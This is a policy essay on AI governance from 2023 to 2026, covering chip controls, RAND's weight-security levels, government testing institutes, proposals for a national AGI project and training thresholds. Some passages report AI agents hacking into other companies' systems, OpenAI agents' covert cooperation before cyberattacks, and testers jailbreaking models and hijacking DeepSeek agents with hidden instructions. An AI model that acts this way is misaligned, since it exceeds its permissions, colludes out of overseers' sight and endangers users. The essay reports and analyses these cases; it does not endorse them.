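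Scher and Thiergart's point about concentration still holds, since a treaty is easier to negotiate if fewer countries own large numbers of chips. Supporters of the controls also cite testimony that they have slowed China's progress in making AI chips, which would mean that the controls have so far held back China's chip industry more than they have pushed it towards self-sufficiency. And if Amodei is right that China will build its own industry with or without the controls, they cause little of the harm that Marsh attributes to them.

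Tracking would partly address the objection about smuggling. A ban on sales to China combined with reliable location checks everywhere else would leave fewer new chips unaccounted for, which would help both a blockade and a treaty. It would not account for chips already smuggled into China, and their number would grow as long as a ban ran without tracking. Marsh's objection is therefore stronger against the controls of 2022 to 2026 than against the package now before Congress.

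Controls on chipmaking equipment are a possible compromise. They slow China's efforts to supply itself, whereas a ban on finished chips encourages them. Marsh considers equipment controls somewhat more promising, especially if Washington then lets China buy chips that report their location, but warns that the controls could speed up China's own equipment industry in the long run. Secretary of State Marco Rubio supports them as a way to keep America's lead. Rubio and Marsh could both support the Match Act, but they would probably disagree about whether to sell China the chips it could no longer make.

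### RAND's five security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights does not need the chips that trained it, so supporters of chip controls often want weight protection too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, provides the usual scale for measuring that protection. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a software flaw, and ranks attackers by their resources. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably stop the attacker at the corresponding rank.

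| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
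| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At the lower levels, a company mostly needs good ordinary practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights and letting few employees access them. The top level would need isolated networks, special hardware and help from national security agencies. Nevo and colleagues expected reaching it to take years.

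One of the stronger defences against weight theft is a slow outside connection, which Plan A would require. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries 10 kilobytes a second, copying the weights out would take over six years, yet the model could still send more than 1,500 words of text each second. A real service with millions of users would need a faster connection, which would make the weights faster to steal, so companies have to balance security against sales.

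### What strong security hides

The race camp wants SL5 because a stolen model would end America's lead. Some people who favor slowing down want it for the same reason. Under Plan B, if China stole the weights, the government would lose the time it had planned to spend on alignment.

Marsh accepts that SL5 would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but argues that it could backfire because "bad security is kind of like transparency". Foreign spies might be the first outsiders to notice an intelligence explosion, and a fully secure data centre could hide it from them. Good security might also speed up the race, because companies have less reason to spend billions on a model they expect rivals to steal.

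Theft is a poor source of transparency because it informs the thief, who has no reason to tell the public, the American government or anyone else who might demand that the project stop. It also gives the thief a working model. A government that wants to know about a laboratory's progress can require reports, send in testers and protect employees who speak out, without making the weights easier to steal. Even if the weights were secure, outsiders could still see power use and chip purchases. Marsh's objection therefore applies most strongly to security without any duty to disclose, which is roughly what secrecy laws alone would produce.

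Disclosure at home would not fully replace espionage, however. Chinese officials have little reason to believe American companies' reports about themselves, and may trust only their own spies. If those spies lost access, the officials might assume the worst and speed up AI development, or threaten data centres they could no longer monitor. A treaty could replace spying with inspections, but a government pursuing a lead in AI would be unlikely to accept them.

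The claim about incentives looks weaker. Nobody had SL5 security in 2024, when Nevo and colleagues described it as years away, yet the leading companies kept spending more on each generation of models. Fear of theft may have slowed them a little, but competition plainly mattered more.

These disagreements have not yet split a coalition, because no American law requires a security level. The November rule did, however, remove one legal protection for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for exporting those of the most advanced closed models, although in June the government had used export-control law against Anthropic's models. A company can now send its best model to a foreign data centre without that licence, though removing the requirement did not make the weights easier to steal. Andreessen would welcome the change, while Aschenbrenner had warned about placing such models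 in foreign data centres at all.

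## Government testing of AI models, 2023–2026

Governments have done some of the testing of AI models since 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up a small public body to test them for safety. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the bodies' names, and the American body also began measuring China's progress in AI.

### What the first institutes were for

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where he was hosting the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. Its stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It would test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and how easily users could get around a model's safeguards. It would also study bias, effects on democracy, and the risk of people losing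 control of a model. The institute could not regulate companies and did not plan to certify any model as safe.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Days earlier, President Biden had signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests. The institute itself could test models only with the companies' consent, which Anthropic and OpenAI gave in August 2024.

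Government testing always had official purposes besides safety. The full title of Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* lists American leadership and national security objectives before safety. The memorandum directed the U.S. AI Safety Institute to test whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. People who wanted to win the AI race and people who wanted to slow it down could both support those tests.

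In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. In most cases, the American testers got past the built-in safeguards with publicly known methods.

### The mandates of 2025

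The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses such as fraud and child sexual abuse images. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The joint test of Claude supports his account, since it did not cover bias.

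President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, ending the compulsory reports. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The table compares what each body was meant to examine before and after the change.

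| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Strength of safeguards | Kept | Kept, as the security of AI systems |
| Models acting outside human control | Kept | No longer named |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | No longer named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Added a dedicated team | Not named |
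| Abilities and hidden weaknesses of foreign models | Not named | Added |
| State of international competition in AI | Not named | Added |

Advocates of civil rights and consumer protection lost more than people who feared catastrophe did. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected to the removal of bias from the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute. Both countries kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that people who feared catastrophe wanted. Britain also kept research on losing control of AI, and in July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

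On paper, the American mandate was a greater setback for people concerned about loss of control. It listed cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples of demonstrable risks, so CAISI could still test for loss of control, but a risk that has not yet occurred is hard to call demonstrable.

### Ranking Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. It tested three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, against four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

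The evaluators also tried to hijack the models by hiding hostile instructions in material that a model would read while carrying out a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow those instructions. When the evaluators used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. In 2026 it compared a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with American models.

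The hijacking result would have been useful to the old institute, because an AI system that follows hidden instructions is dangerous to its users wherever it was built. The count of Communist Party claims mainly helps the US government persuade other countries to buy American AI.

Supporters of an AI race look at the gap in ability between American and Chinese models to see whether America is still ahead. People who want the leading country to use part of its lead for safety work need the same figure to judge how long it can wait. The two groups would disagree about what to do if the gap closed, because race supporters would want to speed up and the others would have a stronger reason to seek an agreement with Beijing.

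### The May agreements and the June order

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Five leading American developers had agreed to government tests, although the administration had been expected to turn CAISI away from safety.

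Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. He had rejected an earlier draft, dated 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the two texts. The draft would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before release, and the signed order cut this to 30.

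The order assigns duties to officials but none to developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

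Trump's order is voluntary, and its test covers only cyber abilities. Biden's order, which Trump had repealed 17 months earlier, made the largest developers report to the government and dealt with subjects from privacy to discrimination. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* therefore overstates the return to Biden's policy when it calls the new order a "full circle."

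A model that scores well on the NSA's test could help attackers, but it could also help defenders find flaws in their own software. The order therefore directs the cybersecurity agency to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A month's head start is useful for this defensive work, but it is unlikely to be enough time to repair a model if tests reveal that it has dangerous goals. The order does not provide for that case.

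Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that by mid-August officials had drawn up the framework for these reviews but decided not to publish it. On 9 September, a coalition of policy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups accepted the testing and praised the administration's efforts on AI, but said the framework "must be public".

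### Company auditors and a presidential task force

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord was voluntary and created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

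Each company promised to monitor its own models and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the same controls, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. That leaves the companies a great deal of control over who examines them and how. (Dario Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies.)

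The accord covers more than CAISI's 2025 mandate did. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' promise to monitor the "alignment" of their models and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Loss of control was therefore part of official policy again, but companies and their auditors were to check for it.

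On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which also quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting it asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

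Under the charter, the force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the final report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Sacks, whose concerns had reportedly stopped the May draft, is an outside member. Two Democrats in Congress criticised the project. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

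Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, wants both to win the AI race and to check the companies' claims. He said the government would not simply take the companies' word that they had tested their products, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But he opposed a general slowdown because other countries would continue without the United States. Kupor seems to see testing as a way to make the race safer, and he did not suggest that a bad result should end it.

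### Whether the new purpose hurt the tests

By November 2026 the American testing office had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a much smaller public role. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director had left within days of being hired that spring, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let politics alter the findings, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

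The British institute was still publishing results in December, when it reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company with valuable research. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting attacks. These conditions made the attack easier than a real one, but the institute considered the result a low estimate of the models' abilities. It also said both models had carried out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

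The comparison suggests that replacing "safety" with "security" did little harm by itself, since both countries did it and only the American office stopped publishing. Money may explain part of the difference. The Associated Press puts the American office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American office more money and support, so not all of the industry wanted the shortage. More money and a permanent director might get the reports published again, in which case the stoppage would be a failure of execution.

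The classified test is different because the June order made it secret by design. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA has good reason to hide the details of a test for hacking ability, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. But the British reports show that a government can publish the main results without revealing the whole test. The White House and the policy groups are therefore only partly in conflict. The administration can use unpublished results, while people who want public pressure or new laws cannot, but a published summary could satisfy both.

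American testing probably continued in 2025 because of its security purpose. An office with a mandate from Biden and "safety" in its name was an obvious candidate for closure, yet it kept most of its subjects and gained three more companies. Tests also helped end the export-control order the government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The main things safety advocates lost were access to the results and an explicit government mandate to look for loss of control.

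Other camps want more from testing than either office provides. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who prefers wide access to AI, called the accord "a significant positive step". Sayash Kapoor, also in the diffusion camp, says there is still no standard way to test AI agents in real conditions, and that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Secret tests also do not reassure Beijing, which is a concern for the deterrence camp.

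MIRI's researchers put little trust in good test scores, so a larger budget for either office would not satisfy them. They could still use bad results as a public warning if the offices published them.

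## Proposals for a government-led AGI project, 2023–2026

Under government testing, companies still mostly decide what they build. Since 2023, some safety advocates and some race advocates have wanted states to take charge of AGI development. Both groups propose a single project at a heavily guarded site, with competitors shut out. They disagree about whether China should take part, and many of their other differences follow from that.

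### One laboratory for the world

The first of these proposals was motivated by safety. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a treaty that would create the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Nobody else could train a model using more than a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggested 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used. Cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use, so they would enforce the limit in member countries. Members would also deny AI chips to countries that refused to join.

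The Consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest at the time, and try to make them provably safe before building slightly more capable ones. If it could not prove that a system was safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped to find designs with predictable limits but admitted that they had little evidence for them.

Researchers would work in separate teams on a network cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Every country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only a few vetted people would do the most advanced research. Member governments would therefore have to trust work their own scientists might not be allowed to see. The proposal does not explain how members would vote. *Taking control* (2023), which recommends the same Consortium,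 would have "world leaders and AI experts" decide when innovation is safe and beneficial, but they could easily disagree.

Miotti developed the idea further a year later in *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase is the 20-year ban on superintelligence. The next would create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, including a commission to oversee the limits and a joint laboratory called GUARD. One reader of the announcement called the plan a variant of an intelligence Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, partly to shorten the arms race. But shareholders would have a reason to want stronger models sooner, which would work against the plan's long delay.

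### An American Manhattan Project

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, forecast that the American government would be leading AGI development by 2027 or 2028. His main comparison was the Manhattan Project. He presented the forecast mainly as a prediction, though he also called the project the only sane option. He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that would work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

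A safety advocate could have given some of his reasons. He thought competing start-ups might rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety. He also thought that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment the highest priority rating for government orders. The recommendation did not specify a chain of command or any conditions for stopping work.

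In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) tried to work out how a government-led AGI project would operate. They spent a year on the study for Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Most of the officials and security specialists they asked doubted that the government could run the research day to day, so Harris and Harris proposed a partnership in which a department, probably Energy, would supervise while companies built the models. Investors would earn returns on products that were safe to sell. Public money would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund.

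Harris and Harris also shared some of the slowdown camp's fears about losing control of AI. They discussed the risk with 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies, a small and informal sample, and reported that typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10% to 80%. They nevertheless rejected cooperation with Beijing under current conditions, because no national security professional they had spoken to took the idea seriously.

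### What "one project" leaves open

The table compares the three more detailed proposals.

| Question | Hausenloy and colleagues | Situational Awareness | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Any country that signs, ideally including the United States and China | The United States and democratic allies | The United States, which would share benefits with allies |
| Who commands? | An international body with unspecified voting rules | The US government, perhaps with Senate-confirmed officials | The US government supervises and companies build |
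| What is secret? | Sensitive research, even from member countries until reviewers clear it | Model weights and research methods | Weights, sensitive designs and major decisions |
| When does work stop? | When researchers cannot prove a system safe | When leaders judge that a delay is worth the risk | After a serious breach, or if control or oversight looks likely to fail |
| How does it end? | Members share the benefits of safe AI | Companies develop civilian uses and the government keeps military ones | An "offramp" moves safe products into the market |

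The Commission's recommendation is only a partial answer to the first question, since an American programme to win a race would exclude China. *A Narrow Path* is closest to the Consortium. It proposes international control, a long ban and, finally, research into powerful AI that people can keep under control.

A project's membership largely determines how much it would lose by pausing. If a test suggested that the next model may be hiding its goals, the safety team might ask for three months to investigate. If every major power belonged to the Consortium and the ban worked, the project would lose only time. An American project with a nine-month lead could take two such delays and stay ahead, but a third would use up the lead. Aschenbrenner describes almost the same problem, in which unclear safety results arrive just as intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights. He would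 leave the decision to whoever was in command.

Harris and Harris give clearer grounds for a halt, but they insist on speed. Their first strategy is to slow China's progress so that the United States has time to solve the control problem. The Consortium would face similar pressure if China stayed out, and its proposers chose not to discuss whether a worldwide ban was politically feasible.

The plans also differ in how they would treat outsiders. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer other countries, including non-democracies, the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, but his offer has no equivalent of the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament, so the countries that accepted it could be more resentful. The Consortium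 would give every member a claim to the benefits, though whoever decided that a system was safe would also decide when sharing began.

A bill to fund a secure national AI laboratory could attract supporters of both approaches, because they agree on protecting model weights and reducing competition between companies. They would probably split once the laboratory's director had to decide whether to admit Chinese scientists or approve a larger training run without proof of safety. More money would not settle either question. This is only a prediction, since no such laboratory exists.

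They could also disagree about secrecy. The vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner wanted to involve Congress so that this would not happen again. Harris and Harris concluded that the project would use too much electricity for the government to hide it. China would know that the project existed, but not whether it was close to success or had paused for safety.

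### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that an American bid for superintelligence assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without trying to stop the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage it. A large data centre would be easy to find and hard to protect.

Harris and Harris supply evidence for the second part of that objection. After visiting a data centre with former special forces operators, they reported that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. They say a cheap addition to the building could block the simplest version of the attack. They redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

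They reply that private development would also provoke sabotage. China could wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then steal the model, wreck the company's data centre and finish the work itself. They think a government project could at least defend itself, and they want it to include offensive operations against Chinese projects from the start.

This reply weakens the case for leaving development to companies, but it does not show that a national project would be safer. Beijing cannot be sure what an American company intends, but it would have little doubt about the purpose of a programme set up to win a race and given its own sabotage unit. Harris and Harris accept that their project would encourage China to speed up and to interfere.

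They also note, crediting Hendrycks, that sabotage does less damage to a country that is not racing. An attack on its data centre might stop the country from using or improving its best model for a while, but it could keep a copy of the weights safely elsewhere. A country in a race would have to choose between falling behind and moving its work to a less secure site. A Consortium that included the main rivals would remove much of the motive for sabotage and could recover from an attack without hurrying.

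### Power and incompetence

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for a single Western project in a 2024 analysis for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They thought merging Western efforts would reduce racing between companies but might intensify the race with China, and they were unsure how it would affect security. They tentatively opposed centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power by removing competing projects that might otherwise check one another.

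Aschenbrenner replies to this kind of worry that the American military could already seize power, but is prevented by laws, courts and customs, such as generals refusing illegal orders. He adds that nobody tries to limit the power that nuclear weapons give the government by giving companies their own bombs. He also argues that the company boards meant to restrain AI executives failed the first time they were tested.

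A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, but Aschenbrenner himself warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. An official in charge of The Project might need equally few people. AI systems would not necessarily refuse an illegal order as a general might, so his comparison is somewhat weaker in the situation that worries him most.

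Harris and Harris accept that constitutional checks were not designed for this much power. They propose requiring several leaders to approve major decisions, protecting whistleblowers, letting overseers speak directly to researchers, and barring anyone from using the most persuasive models alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has already taken control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features, along with plans for dealing with a power grab inside the project. Such rules could help if they were in place early, though the person they were meant to restrain might be able to rewrite them.

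Sharing control between countries would be harder to undo. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* calls for a temporary monopoly on AGI, because this would make it possible to pause development, and even a few months' pause could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion. It also argues that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's proposed alliance might help prevent that. He cites the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent. A similar promise about AGI would restrain the United States only if its allies could enforce it.

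Marsh's post for the AI Futures Project also raises the danger of concentrated power, and adds that the government might run the project badly. Aschenbrenner expected officials to be late and clumsy, and recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his nuclear research. But he argued that relying on start-ups would be worse.

Harris and Harris would limit the government to supervision, which should reduce the damage from official incompetence. But company executives would then have more control over the work, and concern about those executives was one reason for having a project. Extra sign-offs would restrain the executives but slow the work. A Consortium could accept the delay more easily than a project trying to stay ahead of China, although decisions among dozens of governments might be even slower. Supporters of a halt would reject a national project even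 if it were well run.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the official programme that most resembles these proposals. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and puts the Energy Department in charge, as Harris and Harris had suggested for their project. The department is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a platform for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

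The Genesis Mission aims to use AI to speed up science. It is not a government AGI project in the sense of these proposals, since it does not merge the leading companies, take control of their most capable models or stop them from training new ones elsewhere. But it gives the Energy Department experience of working with those companies and a secure computing platform, both of which would be useful if a president later wanted something closer to The Project.

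The schemes of 2026 did not put the government in charge of AGI development either. The White House accord left development with the companies, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy. No group of governments has created anything like the Consortium.

In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years, which Harris and Harris valued at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. They saw it as a possible Chinese equivalent of a government-led AGI project and thought it could be a first step towards a coordinated national effort. The financing is evidence of state support for AI, but not of a single project to build superintelligence.

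Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast has not yet failed. He thought companies might agree to merge, much as they had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. In the 2026 accord, they again made voluntary commitments but remained separate competitors.

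## Trigger thresholds: when a shared measure must lead to action, 2023–2026

A trigger threshold is a stated level of computing power, capability or harm at which a rule requires action. Companies or governments can use one to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. People with different goals for AI policy can often agree on how to measure a model, but they may still disagree about what action a threshold should require, because that depends on their goals.

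If a test showed that a model was very good at hacking, the race camp would want it for the armed forces, the slowdown camp would hold it back, and the halt camp would want to stop anyone from training a stronger one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) uses this problem to argue against a voluntary moratorium. Militaries want the abilities that are supposed to make everyone stop, so finding them might speed up the race.

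Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by requiring very little of developers whose models pass the threshold. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the first bill, endorsed the second.

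### One training run under four sets of rules

A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would use 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about two months, if each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second.

President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, would have required nothing for this run, because its threshold was 10^26, twice the run's size. Above that level, a company had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the weights, and its safety test results. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mostly on biological sequence data, so a run of this size on such data would have been 500 times the threshold.

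SB 53 would also require nothing at first, but it counts later training, so the developer would cross the threshold if it spent another 6 × 10^25 FLOP improving the model. A large developer above the threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk by harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company for breaking its published plan, which the company writes itself.

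The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". A company that wants to sell such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that the model does not pose this risk. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but exceeding the compute threshold is not enough to trigger this.

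The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Rules | Threshold (FLOP) | Size of the run compared with the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, now revoked | 10^26 | Half | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Half | Nothing, unless later training takes the total over the threshold |
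| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 5 times | Notification, testing and incident reports |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 for a ban | 50 times | Prohibition |

The treaty's limit on chips fits its limits on training. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored sites, would take about a century to complete this run and two years to reach the banned level. They would take only a week to reach the level that requires approval, so very small projects could still break the rules if nobody reported them.

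Scher and colleagues set the caps low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their ban would cover new training runs as large as those that produced DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), but people could keep using the models they already have. Members could change the caps later.

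A fixed cap becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in about three and a half years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. This is one reason the treaty would restrict research as well as computing power. People who only want to know which companies to supervise can tolerate this drift for longer, since they can lower the reporting threshold when they notice it.

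### If-then commitments

Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid some of this drift. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, described them as if-then commitments. If a model has a particular dangerous ability, its developer must have specific protections in place, and must delay the model if those protections aren't ready. For example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon might have to prove that outsiders could not steal the weights or trick the model into helping.

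Promises to act if AI models develop dangerous abilities can attract people who disagree about how soon that will happen. A sceptic who thinks such abilities are decades away gives up little by making the promise, while someone who expects them next year gets the promise in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

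The companies chose to decide for themselves what counted as intolerable, and opinions on that differ enormously. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near that level. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and Anthropic continued to develop AI. The low end of his range is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

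A test result rarely settles whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because evaluators using poor methods may miss a dangerous ability. A company can therefore act when it finds the ability or when it can no longer rule it out. The second rule would slow development much sooner.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would give novices significant help with weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. The if-then commitment worked, though it was fairly easy to keep because the safeguards were ready.

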